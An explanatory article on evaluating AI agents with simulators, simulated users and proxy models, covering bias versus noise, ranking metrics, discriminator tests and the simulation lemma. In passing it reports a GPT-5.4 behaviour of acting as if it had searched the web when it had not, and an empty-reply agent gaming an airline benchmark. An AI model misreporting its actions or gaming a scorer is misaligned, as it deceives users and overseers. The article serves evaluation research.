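# Choosing simulators and proxy models for testing AI systems

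## What evaluators replace when they cannot test the real thing

In AI testing, a proxy is anything an evaluator uses in place of part of the real situation. Engineers run driving software on simulated roads, and companies let a language model (a program that generates text) play the customers whom a chatbot will later serve. The evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about the target, which consists of the real system, its real users and the setting in which they meet. A test with a proxy yields facts about the proxy. Applying those facts to the target requires a further argument, which can fail even when the test ran perfectly.

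Suppose a retailer has built a customer-service agent, a language model that can talk with customers, look up orders and issue refunds. Before launch, the retailer wants to know how many wrongful refunds the agent will issue per thousand conversations in its first month with real customers. A wrongful refund is one that the company's rules forbid.

Companies have already paid for errors of this sort. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes one such case. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such rule, and in February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. Unlike that chatbot, which only promised money, the retailer's agent can issue payments itself.

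### The parts of a test

To test the refund agent early, an evaluator can replace the surroundings, the people or the AI system itself. In every case, a scorer has to read the record of each conversation and decide whether a wrongful refund occurred.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) comes close to this test. Its retail half replaces the surroundings with an invented shop that has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent reads or changes the shop's records through 15 tools written as Python functions. GPT-4 plays the customers and receives a private instruction for each case. In one case it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions, and who is in debt, sad and "very brief". The agent cannot see the instruction, so it has to learn about the customer by asking. At the end, a short program scores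 the agent by comparing the shop's database with the only outcome that the rules and the customer's wishes allow, and by checking that the agent's messages contain the right amounts.

Yao and colleagues replaced everything except the AI system. A retailer whose new agent is unfinished might use a stand-in for it too, such as the previous version or a smaller model from the same developer.

A test can combine real and simulated parts. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) surveys 235 studies of driving tests, divides a test set-up into six components, and classifies each by whether it is real. For example, a physical control computer can receive simulated camera images, and a real car can drive among virtual traffic. Readers therefore learn rather little from the statement "We tested it in simulation" unless they know which parts were simulated.

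The scorer is needed even for a test in the real setting, where somebody has to go through the actual refunds and say which of them broke the rules. It can also be wrong when everything else in the test is right. Yao and colleagues concede that their scorer will pass an agent that issues a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which the shop's rules require. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found a worse fault in the airline half of the same benchmark. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible (a customer asks to change a ticket that the rules do not let anyone change), and the correct result is an unchanged database. An agent that returned empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks and beat an agent running on GPT-4o. The retailer faces the same problem, since an agent that never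 replies issues no wrongful refunds, so it also has to count the legitimate refunds that the agent failed to make.

### Ways of building a proxy

A simulator is a program or model that returns how the environment would respond to each action the tested system takes. In a hand-written simulator, people write the rules as code. For example, when the agent calls the return function on a delivered order, the order's status always changes to "return requested". Fixed rules make a strange result easy to trace, but the simulator contains only what its makers thought to include. Language models can now write such code too, and *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of more than 1,000 environments made this way.

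A learned world model gets its rules from training on records of what followed each action. It then predicts the next state from the current state and an action, $\hat{s}_{t+1} = M(s_t, a_t)$. In the refund test, the state would be the order records and the conversation so far, and the action would be a call to the refund tool. The same formula fits a customer, whose next message is the state that follows the agent's reply. Such a model can imitate environments that nobody could write as code, but Li and colleagues criticize its predictions as hard to verify and prone to drift over long runs.

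The quickest method is to describe the customer or the refund tool in a prompt and have a language model play that role, filling in the rest itself. This requires no training or code. The model's responses can be no better than its knowledge of such customers and tools, and when it lacks that knowledge, it tends to invent something plausible.

Records of past use can also serve as a proxy. The evaluator takes a real conversation between a customer and the old agent, cuts it off after one of the customer's messages, and has the new agent write the next reply. The customer's words are real, but the customer cannot react to the new reply.

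All of these leave the AI system in place, but a proxy model replaces it. The proxy may be an earlier version, a smaller relative, or a copy that researchers have altered to show the behaviour they want to study. Even a crude proxy can predict as well as a more elaborate method. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways after release. They compared their method, which replays recorded conversations, with the assumption that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the previous one. The assumption did at least as well in nine of the 20 categories.

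### Why evaluators accept proxies, and what they give up

The refund example closely resembles a case at Nubank, a bank whose chat agent in Brazil handles questions about card deliveries and replacements. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes the bank's options for testing the agent. Staff could write test cases by hand, but these would cover only the situations somebody thought of. They could also run a live A/B test, giving some customers the new version and others the old one. This would measure the real outcome, but failures would affect real customers. Nubank added a simulation between the two, in which language models played the customers and the answers from the bank's tools were invented. It sent only the promising versions on to a live test.

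Speed and cost were a large part of simulation's appeal. A batch of 100 simulated conversations took under ten minutes on average, and the team tried 29 configurations of the agent in more than 16,000 conversations, which it says would have been impractical with live customers alone. Alcobaça and colleagues also report 4.4 days of development per version with simulation, against 21.2 without it. The comparison is loose because the slower figure comes from an earlier agent with a narrower job, and a team usually gets faster the second time. Real-world testing is far less practical for self-driving cars. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite an estimate that the cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road to show a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers, and a change to the software can mean gathering the evidence again.

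Safety is a separate reason to use a substitute, and for some tests it is the decisive one. Looking for failures on a public road puts other road users at risk. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) points out that emulated tools let an evaluator watch an agent try to delete records or transfer money without affecting real records or money.

Evaluators can also reset a simulated environment to the same starting point, which they can't do with real customers. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test for agents that answer the telephone, gives every call a fresh copy of the card service with its own database. Nothing that happens in one call can affect the next, and two agents can face identical cases.

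Sometimes there is also nothing real to observe yet. The records that would settle the retailer's question will exist only after release, too late to prevent the first bad refunds.

What the evaluator gives up depends on the part replaced. Nubank's simulation stops when the agent calls a tool, and Alcobaça and colleagues say it does not test the behaviour of the bank's own systems, their delays or the lasting effects of an action. That could matter a good deal for the retailer. If the payment system sometimes answers late and the agent tries again, a customer may receive the refund twice. If the simulated payment system always answers at once, the test will not reveal this error. Simulated people also differ from real ones. Those in *Lost in Simulation* (2026) asked more questions than human users and were more polite, which makes them less suitable for testing whether an agent gives in to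 pushy customers.

Evaluators do occasionally run the real test. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, the agent sold goods at a loss and let employees talk it into discounts. Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, which ran the trial with Anthropic, concluded that simulated tests miss how AI behaves under real economic and social pressure. He may well be right, but a month in one shop can only expose a weakness. It can't show how often that weakness occurs, which the retailer needs to know.

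### Fidelity, coverage and the reality gap

A rollout is one complete run of a system, such as a refund conversation from the first message to the last. In robotics and reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward), a policy is whatever takes in observations and chooses actions. The refund agent is a policy in this sense, which is unrelated to a company's refund policy.

Fidelity is how closely a proxy reproduces a stated property of the target. The property has to be stated because a proxy can reproduce one property well and another badly. When Alcobaça and colleagues compared simulated with real conversations for four versions of the card agent, the same versions came out best and worst in both. Yet customers wrote 50 words or fewer in total in 89.0% of the real conversations, compared with only 22.4% of the simulated ones. The simulation would be acceptable for choosing between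 versions, but not for studying how the agent copes with terse, ambiguous requests.

Coverage is the share of the target's important situations that the test can produce. A simulated shop may reproduce every ordinary return faithfully but include no customer who asks for a refund while also disputing the charge with the card company. Its fidelity is fine for the situations it includes, but it cannot test how an AI system handles the double payment that could result.

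Lambertenghi and colleagues define the simulation-to-reality gap, or reality gap, as the difference between what one gets from a simulated representation and from its real counterpart. The gap can mislead evaluators in either direction. If the simulated customers are easier to refuse than real ones, the retailer sees few wrongful refunds and, with false confidence, releases an agent it should have held back. If the simulated refund tool returns garbled order data that the real one never would, the retailer sees wrongful refunds that no customer could obtain, and its engineers spend weeks on false alarms.

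### Random error and bias

The same refund case can produce different results on two runs, because the agent and the simulated customer both choose their words partly by chance. When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, then a leading model, it solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of solving a task on all eight of eight attempts was only about 25%. Chance also determines which cases end up in the test. Both sources produce random error, which shrinks as the evaluator adds rollouts on new cases.

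Bias is the part that does not shrink. Let $p$ be the true rate of wrongful refunds in the target, $q$ the rate that the proxy would show after endlessly many rollouts, and $\hat{q}$ the rate that the evaluator measures in $n$ of them. The total error then splits in two:

$$\hat{q} - p = (\hat{q} - q) + (q - p).$$

The term $\hat{q} - q$ is random error. When the rollouts are independent, its typical size is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$, so running a hundred times as many rollouts makes it ten times smaller. The term $q - p$ is the bias, which does not depend on $n$.

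Suppose an agent would wrongly refund 2% of real customers but only 1% of simulated ones, because the simulated customers argue less. After 200 simulated conversations, the retailer might see two wrongful refunds, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 3.6%. That interval is wide enough to include the true rate of 2%. After 20,000 conversations with 200 wrongful refunds, the interval narrows to about 0.9% to 1.1%, and the true rate is well outside it.

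Nubank's data contain a bias of roughly this kind. One version of the card agent had an average failure score of 0.556 in simulation and 0.437 in production. With 250 simulated and 1,000 real conversations, chance alone would typically produce a difference of at most about 0.035, so the observed 0.119 is hard to attribute to chance, even considering that this version had the largest discrepancy of the four. Evaluators also cannot count on measuring the bias once and subtracting it, because it can vary with task difficulty. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports a comparison with human users in which simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

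More rollouts do not always reduce even the random part. Running an agent on the same 115 retail tasks a thousand times would measure its performance on those tasks very precisely, but would not show how well it does on other retail tasks. In guidance that Executive Gov summarises, the US standards agency NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider population of similar questions.

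*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) sorts earlier work on simulated tests into methods that reduce variance (random error) and methods that correct bias. It also observes that simulated data are easy to produce while real data stay scarce. Evaluators therefore have plenty of the data that help reduce random error but little of the data that would reveal bias. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) sensibly argues that this is no reason to reject stand-ins for people, provided that evaluators check them as part of the test.

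Such a check needs some observation of the target. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate smart-home devices, first in an advanced simulator and then on physical equipment. All 240 trials with lights passed in the simulator. A camera pointed at the real lights recorded 42 failures, each shorter than a second, which a check of the final state could not detect. More trials in the simulator would presumably not have revealed them.

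## Which kind of accuracy each evaluation question needs

The camera in the smart-light trials checked one property of the simulator, whether the lights stayed in the right state from start to finish. Observing the target takes time and money, so an evaluator can rarely check every property. The choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The retailer with the refund agent could ask any of the five questions below, and each requires a different kind of accuracy from the simulated shop and its customers.

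| Question | What the proxy must preserve | What it may get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which system is better? | The order of the candidates, at least where they really differ by a lot | The success rate of every candidate |
| How often does it fail? | The failure rate, for the mix of cases found in the target | The look and wording of individual runs |
| How and why does it fail? | The kinds of failure, their causes and their relative shares | The total number of failures |
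| Under what conditions does it start to fail? | The point at which failures begin as a condition gets harder | How common that condition is in the target |
| Does a change help? | The direction of the difference between the old and new versions, and preferably its size | Any error that affects both versions equally |

### Putting systems in the right order

Suppose an evaluator tests $N$ systems both with the proxy and in the target. Let $p_i$ be the real success rate of system $i$ and $q_i$ its success rate with the proxy. Researchers most often compare the two with the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points $(p_i, q_i)$ follow a straight line:

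$$r = \frac{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)(q_i-\bar q)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (q_i-\bar q)^2}}.$$

The bars denote averages. A value of 1 means that all the points lie on one rising line, and 0 means that there is no linear relation. The Spearman correlation ignores the rates and compares only the rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between a system's rank with the proxy and its rank in the target, and no two systems tie, then

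$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}.$$

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, found both measures wanting. They built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing robot policies that were trained on real data, and they wanted it to preserve the policies' relative performance without copying their behaviour exactly. Pearson correlation can mark down a simulator that ranks every policy correctly, merely because the points follow a curve. It also swings widely when the policies perform almost equally well in reality, since noise then moves the points as much as any true difference does. Spearman correlation treats all swaps of neighbouring systems alike, however much the two systems really differ. Li, Hsu and colleagues therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation:

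$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|p_i-p_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(q_i<q_j)\neq(p_i<p_j)\big].$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the proxy and the target disagree about which of two systems is better, and 0 otherwise. For each system, the formula takes the largest real difference among the pairs that the proxy puts in the wrong order. It then averages these differences over all systems, so lower is better.

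Suppose four agents succeed in 40, 50, 69 and 70% of real cases, and the proxy swaps the top two. The Spearman correlation is 0.8 and the MMRV is 0.005. If the third agent's real rate is 60% instead of 69%, the Spearman correlation stays at 0.8, but the MMRV rises to 0.05 because choosing the wrong agent now loses ten percentage points of success instead of one. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which concerns robot policies that act on images and instructions, reports Spearman for the order, Pearson for the trend in the scores, and MMRV for serious mistakes in choosing.

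The choice of data points also affects the correlation. *H2RBench* (2026), another robot benchmark, calculates its correlations over 16 combinations of method and task. Pooling tasks gives a steadier estimate, but differences in difficulty between them can be enough to produce a high correlation. Suppose method A's real success rate is 80% on an easy task and 20% on a hard one, while method B's is 85% and 25%. If a simulator swaps the two methods' scores on each task, the pooled Pearson correlation is still 0.99, even though the simulator ranks the wrong method first on both tasks. *H2RBench* also uses the MMRV to check the order of methods within each task.

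### Measuring how often a system fails

Suppose four agents succeed in 40, 50, 60 and 70% of cases in reality, and in 60, 70, 80 and 90% in simulation. Every point lies on the line $q = p + 0.2$, where $p$ is the real success rate and $q$ is the simulated one, so both correlations equal 1 and the MMRV is 0. A retailer that wants the best of the four can identify it from the simulation. But if the retailer releases any agent that succeeds in at least 75% of simulated cases, it will release the two that score 80 and 90%, even though their real rates of 60 and 70% are below the threshold.

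For a release bar, the evaluator needs a measure of the gap itself, such as the mean absolute error in success rate:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|q_i-p_i|.$$

Here it is 0.20, or 20 percentage points. A retailer that knew the gap was 20 points for every agent could raise the passing threshold in simulation to 95% and decide correctly. But a correlation can't show the size of the gap, and the next agent's gap may differ.

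A correlation can also be perfect when the differences between the agents' simulated scores are too small to use. If the four agents scored 88, 89, 90 and 91% in simulation, $r$ would again be 1. But the retailer would need about 6,900 simulated runs of each of the top two agents to separate them by twice the standard error of their difference. If those two scored 80 and 90%, 100 runs of each would be enough.

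The mean absolute error has a close relative that averages over levels of task difficulty instead of over agents. *Lost in Simulation* calls it expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_k w_k\,\big|s_k^{\text{sim}}-s_k^{\text{human}}\big|,$$

where $s_k$ is one agent's success rate on tasks of difficulty $k$, with simulated or human users, and $w_k$ is the weight of that level. The absolute value prevents an overestimate on easy tasks from cancelling an underestimate on hard ones. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains language models to play users, reports an error of 0.069 for its own simulator on τ-bench and 0.188 for GPT-5.5 in the same role. It adds that matching people's communication style does not ensure that the task stays as difficult as it was with people.

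*Lost in Simulation* sorts tasks into six difficulty levels by how often the agent succeeded with simulated users in five runs. If the same runs also supply the simulated success rates, the hardest level will include some tasks on which the agent was just unlucky. The agent would then appear to do better with human users on those tasks even if the simulator were perfect.

Absolute error tells an evaluator very little about rare failures. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. After release they measured 35.2. The absolute error is about 0.03 percentage points, which sounds excellent, but there were 21 times as many incidents as predicted. They therefore describe most of their results with a symmetric multiplicative error:

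$$E = \max\left(\frac{q}{p},\frac{p}{q}\right).$$

Predicting half the true rate and predicting double both give $E = 2$. A count of zero would make the ratio infinite, so the rate for $K$ incidents in $n$ replies is calculated as $(K+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$ instead of $K/n$. Zero wrongful refunds in 1,000 conversations would count as a rate of 0.05%, and zero in 100,000 as 0.0005%. When there are no incidents, $E$ therefore depends heavily on the sample size.

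Across 60 predictions, Williams and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the predicted and measured rates. The correlation can be this high despite the 21-fold miss because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others. Among the disallowed-content categories alone, the measured rates ran from 0.8 to 110.2 per 100,000. When rates differ this much, predictions that put them in roughly the right order will correlate strongly with them, even if one prediction is badly wrong.

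### Causes, limits and the effect of a change

An agent can fail as often in simulation as in reality, but for different reasons. The refund agent might misread the return deadline with real customers, but fail in simulation because the simulated customers give it wrong order numbers. An engineer who relied on the simulated failures would work on how the agent handles wrong order numbers and miss the deadline error.

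Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, check for this with 483 recorded sessions in which people used an agent built on GPT-5.2. They have simulated users attempt the same tasks and compare each simulated session with its human original. Where both sessions failed, they check whether the fault lay with the same party (the agent, the user or the environment). Where the agent was at fault both times, they check whether it made the same kind of error. They also compare the overall mix of the agent's errors, using the total variation distance:

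$$\mathrm{TVD} = \frac12\sum_k |P_k-Q_k|,$$

where $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the shares of error type $k$ in the real and simulated failures. If missed deadlines make up 70% of the real errors and wrong items 30%, and the simulation reverses these shares, the distance is 0.4. The total number of failures plays no part in the calculation. Kantharuban and Mueller found that simulators ranked differently by their resemblance to people than by how well they reproduced the agent's successes and failures.

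To find out when an agent starts to fail, the evaluator varies one condition and notes where failures begin. The retailer could vary how many times a customer repeats a refused demand, and look for the smallest number $c^*$ at which the agent gives in more than 5% of the time. The simulation must give the right value of $c^*$, but it need not reproduce the share of customers who are that persistent, because the retailer can estimate this from its own records. If every simulated customer gives up after the second refusal, however, the test cannot find a limit at the fourth. Li, Hsu and colleagues check this kind of accuracy separately from the ranking, by comparing how policies respond in simulation and in reality when the surroundings differ from those in their training data.

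A proxy can be badly biased and still show correctly whether a change helps. Write $b = q - p$ for the bias. The difference that the evaluator measures between two versions is then

$$q_{\text{new}}-q_{\text{old}} = (p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}}) + (b_{\text{new}}-b_{\text{old}}),$$

and the bias cancels if it is the same for both. It does not cancel when the change affects something that the proxy gets wrong. If the retailer trains its agent to stand firm against pushy customers and no simulated customer is ever pushy, the simulation will show no benefit.

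Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, tested this with 89 recordings of people directing coding agents. In each recording, they identified the agent's actions that the user had objected to. They then ran two new agents with a simulated user in place of the original one, instructing one agent to repeat those actions and the other to avoid them. The agent that avoided them should score better on a measure that combines the goals it met with the number of messages the user had to send. With the paper's own simulator, that agent won 66.3% of the comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. With a rival simulator, which follows a script of the original user's recorded messages, it won only 55.6%, which could be due to chance.

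Yet the rival's replies were nearly as similar to those of the real users, scoring 45.9 out of 100 on the original recordings, compared with 49.1 for the other simulator. When the new agent departed from the recording, the rival usually had no fitting message and told the agent to continue. No real user saw the new runs, which weakens the test. Kim and colleagues infer from old objections that the more careful agent is better, but showing that such a gain carries over to real use would require separate evidence.

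### Telling real runs from simulated ones

In a discriminator test, a judge receives a real run and a simulated run, usually side by side in random order, and has to say which is real. A judge that can't tell them apart will be right about half the time. The judge may be a person, a language model or a trained classifier. *DIAL* (2025) uses people and classifiers. It trains each classifier on 1,600 sessions and evaluates it on 400, while people judge 100 pairs for each simulator. The human judges' verdicts depended on how well they knew a simulator's quirks, so *DIAL* used a fixed panel of experienced judges.

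The rival simulator in Kim and colleagues' test came from *SWE-Together* (2026), which had earlier tested it with four human judges. The judges mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgments (95% confidence interval 40.5 to 51.6%), and *SWE-Together* concluded that the two were generally indistinguishable. In Kim and colleagues' test, a simulator of the same design showed no significant benefit from an agent that avoided behavior its users were known to complain about.

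In principle, a discriminator test could establish calibration. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the best judge that could possibly exist. The real and simulated rates of any failure visible in the runs must then satisfy

$$|q-p| \le 2a-1.$$

If even this ideal judge could only guess, $a$ would be one half and all such rates would match. Actual judges are less than ideal. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) points out that two things can be indistinguishable only to a particular judge, and that nobody can compare them in every possible context.

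Even a very good judge would struggle to detect a difference in how often rare failures occur. In the earlier example, the agent wrongly refunds 2% of real customers and 1% of simulated ones. If the conversations are otherwise identical, a judge who notices every wrongful refund, and always names the conversation containing one as real, will be right 50.5% of the time. Distinguishing that from guessing by two standard errors would take about 40,000 judgments. The simulation would therefore pass any discriminator test of ordinary size while understating the failure rate by half.

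Williams and colleagues assess realism and compare rates of misbehaviour separately. When they improved their simulated tool responses, the share of pairs in which a language model picked the simulated run as real rose from 11.6% to 49.5%. A poor result in this kind of discriminator test doesn't prove bad calibration either, since a judge can spot simulated customers by their tidy punctuation even if the punctuation doesn't affect the agent's decisions.

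### Bad scenarios behind a good average

Suppose the refund agent handles ten kinds of request. One simulator's estimate of the agent's failure rate is off by 4 percentage points on each kind. A second simulator's estimate is off by 1 point on nine kinds and by 31 points on disputed card charges. Both have an average error of 4 points, but a retailer that used the second simulator would badly misjudge how the agent handles disputed charges.

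*Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (Lin, Wang and Iyengar, 2025) replaces the average with a curve that shows how the gap varies across scenarios, such as kinds of request or survey questions. For any share $\tau$, the curve gives an upper limit on the gap that holds in that share of scenarios. The method assumes no model of how the simulator works or how its gaps are distributed.

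The difficulty is that nobody knows the true value $p_j$ in scenario $j$, only an estimate from $n_j$ real observations. Lin and colleagues therefore assume the worst within reason. They construct a confidence set $C_j$ that contains $p_j$ with probability at least $\gamma_j$, and take the largest gap that any value in the set would allow:

$$\hat\Delta_j = \sup_{u\in C_j} L(u,\hat q_j).$$

Here $\hat q_j$ is the simulated estimate and $L$ is the evaluator's chosen measure of difference. If the confidence set for the rate of wrongful refunds on disputed charges runs from 5 to 15% and the simulated estimate is 4%, the pessimistic gap is 11 points.

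The evaluator then sorts these gaps over all $m$ scenarios and finds $\hat V(\tau)$, the value that a share $\tau$ of them does not exceed. Confidence sets sometimes miss the true value, so some of the pessimistic gaps are too small, possibly in the worst scenarios. To compensate, the evaluator uses a higher quantile as the limit, $\hat V(\bar\gamma\tau + (1-\bar\gamma))$, where $\bar\gamma$ is the average of the $\gamma_j$. With $\bar\gamma = 0.87$, the limit for 90% of scenarios is $\hat V(0.913)$. With high probability over the collected data, the gap in a new scenario from the same population will stay within that limit with probability at least $\tau - \varepsilon_m$, where $\varepsilon_m$ shrinks as the number of scenarios grows.

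Lin and colleagues tried this on 235 questions from the World Values Survey. For each question, they compared the answers of up to 500 people with 200 simulated answers from each of four language models, all now old. GPT-4o had the steadiest curve, while Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 had much larger gaps on their worst questions. All four beat random answering on more than 80% of the questions but did badly on the rest. The curve also gives the conditional value at risk, a single number for the average gap over the worst share $\alpha$ of scenarios.

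The method needs a lot of real data. With 235 questions, even a sharper version of the guarantee, which reads the curve still further to the right, falls about 0.105 short of the stated share, so a limit labelled 90% strictly guarantees slightly less than 80%. With only 50 people per question, the limits were far above the actual gaps, and they came close only from about 500. One observation per scenario is never enough. If half of all single conversations fail, that could mean every kind of request fails half the time or half the kinds always fail, and the data would look the same either way. The guarantee also covers only scenarios drawn from the same population, so a curve based on last year's refund requests gives no guarantee for a kind of request that first appears this year.

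### Judging a world model by the decisions it supports

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address the same problem for learned world models in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?* Researchers now apply the term to many things, including programs that generate video. Yu and colleagues complain that papers often treat a model's realistic-looking videos as evidence that it can test or train robots.

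They arrange the available evidence on a ladder from L0 to L7. Levels L0 to L3 concern the generated video: whether it looks real, matches what a recording shows next, fits the instruction and obeys physics. L4 asks whether a different action produces the correct different result. L5 concerns the accuracy of predicted outcomes, L6 the ranking of policies, and L7 whether people or programs that use the model make better decisions. (Their formula for mean maximum rank violation, one of the L6 measures, counts places in the ranking instead of differences in success rate, so its values are not comparable with those from SIMPLER.)

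Yu and colleagues base their main argument on the difference between predicting and intervening. A model trained on recordings can estimate what usually follows a history $h_t$, written $P(o_{t+1}\mid h_t)$. Choosing an action requires $P(o_{t+1}\mid h_t, do(a_t))$, the result of taking action $a_t$ whether or not anyone would normally take it there. Suppose the robot arm in the training videos nearly always grasps a cup when it approaches one. The model may then show a convincing grasp even when the policy has commanded the arm to stop short, and a bad policy will appear to succeed. Yu and colleagues therefore want developers to state the tasks, policies, time span and use for which they offer a model, and they would not let attractive video make up for a failure at L4, L5 or L6.

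There are reasonable arguments for general measures of realism, and Yu and colleagues concede some of them. Some world models are not meant for control. Visual quality may correlate with usefulness in some domains, and it is much easier to measure. A proper L4 test requires resetting the world to the same state and trying another action, which is easy in a simulator and hard with a real robot. A more serious problem is that a check designed for one decision may not cover the next. The simulator in the four-agent example would pass any test of ranking but approve two agents that should fail. A developer who does not know how others will use a model cannot test every use, but can measure its realism from the start.

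That advantage matters only if realism predicts the quality of decisions. Kim and colleagues' comparison of five simulators of coding users provides a small check. The two with the least realistic replies, which scored 25.6 and 33.2 out of 100 on the original recordings, also failed to separate the careful agent from the careless one. Among the more realistic simulators, the realism score was less informative. The rival simulator and a version of SWE-WhatIf that did not imitate the user's writing style both averaged 45.3 for similarity across original and reworded sessions. The careful agent won 62.9% of comparisons using the SWE-WhatIf version, which was statistically significant, and 55.6% using the rival, which was not. The difference between those two percentages could itself be due to chance.

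The results cover only five simulators, but they favour Yu and colleagues on the main point. A low realism score seems to be an easy way to rule out a simulator, but a high score does not show that the simulator will support the decision at hand. Evaluators who can run only a few real trials should use them to test whether it does.

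## How errors in a simulator carry through to the result

Real trials directly measure a simulator's error. When trials are scarce, an evaluator can also reason from the simulator's individual steps. By a result called the simulation lemma, if the chance of a mistake at each step has a known limit, so does the error in the final score. Kearns and Singh published the lemma in 2002, in work on how a learning system should explore. Lobel and Parr (2024) derived the smallest limit that always holds in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

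### From one wrong step to a wrong score

Suppose a refund conversation has $H$ steps, each consisting of one action by the agent and the response of the shop or the customer. The same action can have several outcomes. If the real payment tool accepts a refund 97% of the time and the simulated one 98%, their acceptance probabilities differ by one percentage point. Let $\delta$ be the largest such difference over all situations and actions.

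Now imagine a real and a simulated conversation side by side, starting from the same state. While their states match, the agent takes the same action in both. With the random draws paired as closely as possible, the next states then agree with probability at least $1-\delta$. The two conversations are therefore still identical after $t$ steps with probability at least $(1-\delta)^t$. They can end differently only if they have separated at some point, so the simulated success rate $q$ and the real rate $p$ satisfy

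$$|q-p| \le 1-(1-\delta)^H.$$

If a simulator has a 1% chance of a wrong transition at each step, the chance of completing 50 steps without one is $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.605. The result could therefore be off by up to 39.5 percentage points. The limit is 9.6 points for 10 steps and 86.6 points for 200. To guarantee an error below 5 points over 50 steps, the simulator could be wrong only about once in 1,000 steps.

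Some tests award points at every step instead of a single pass or fail. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, and the simulated reward is off by at most $\epsilon_R$ when the state is right. While the two runs agree, a step adds at most $\epsilon_R$ to the error. After they separate, it can add a full point. The expected error in the total is then at most

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\Big[(1-\delta)^t\epsilon_R + 1-(1-\delta)^t\Big] \;\le\; \epsilon_R H + \delta\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

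The simpler expression on the right follows because $1-(1-\delta)^t$ is never more than $t\delta$. In this expression, the effect of reward errors grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the effect of transition errors grows with the square of that number, because an early mistake can affect every later step. For 50 steps, $\delta = 0.01$ and perfect rewards, the left side is 10.5 points out of 50 and the right side is 12.25.

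Reinforcement-learning papers more often use runs without a fixed end, in which a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ as much as an immediate one. The number $1/(1-\gamma)$, called the effective horizon, then replaces $H$. Lobel and Parr measure transition error as $\epsilon_T = 2\delta$ and give the usual form of the lemma as

$$|V-\hat V| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2},$$

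where $V$ and $\hat V$ are a policy's real and simulated scores. Their sharper version is

$$|V-\hat V| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible score is 100. For a 1% transition error and perfect rewards, the usual form allows an error of 99, which makes it almost useless, while the sharper form allows 49.7. The usual form is looser because it adds new transition error at every step, even for runs that have already separated.

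### When errors cancel and when they grow

Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches their limit, which shows that the limit cannot be lowered. In the refund test, the equivalent would be an agent that always succeeds with real customers and a simulated customer who has a 1% chance of hanging up at every step. If each hang-up counts as a failure, the agent scores 60.5% over 50 steps. The agent cannot recover from any of the simulator's mistakes in this case, and all of them lower its score.

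Most mistakes are milder. Let $D$ be the probability that the paired real and simulated runs separate at some point. Among the pairs that do, let $q_D$ and $p_D$ be the simulated and real success rates. Then

$$q-p = D\,(q_D-p_D).$$

If 39.5% of the pairs of simulated and real runs diverge, the effect on the overall success rate depends on how often the agent succeeds in those pairs. If it succeeds in 60% of their simulated runs and 70% of their real ones, the simulated success rate is only about 4 percentage points too low. If the two rates are equal, the errors cancel, even though about two in five simulated runs contain a mistake.

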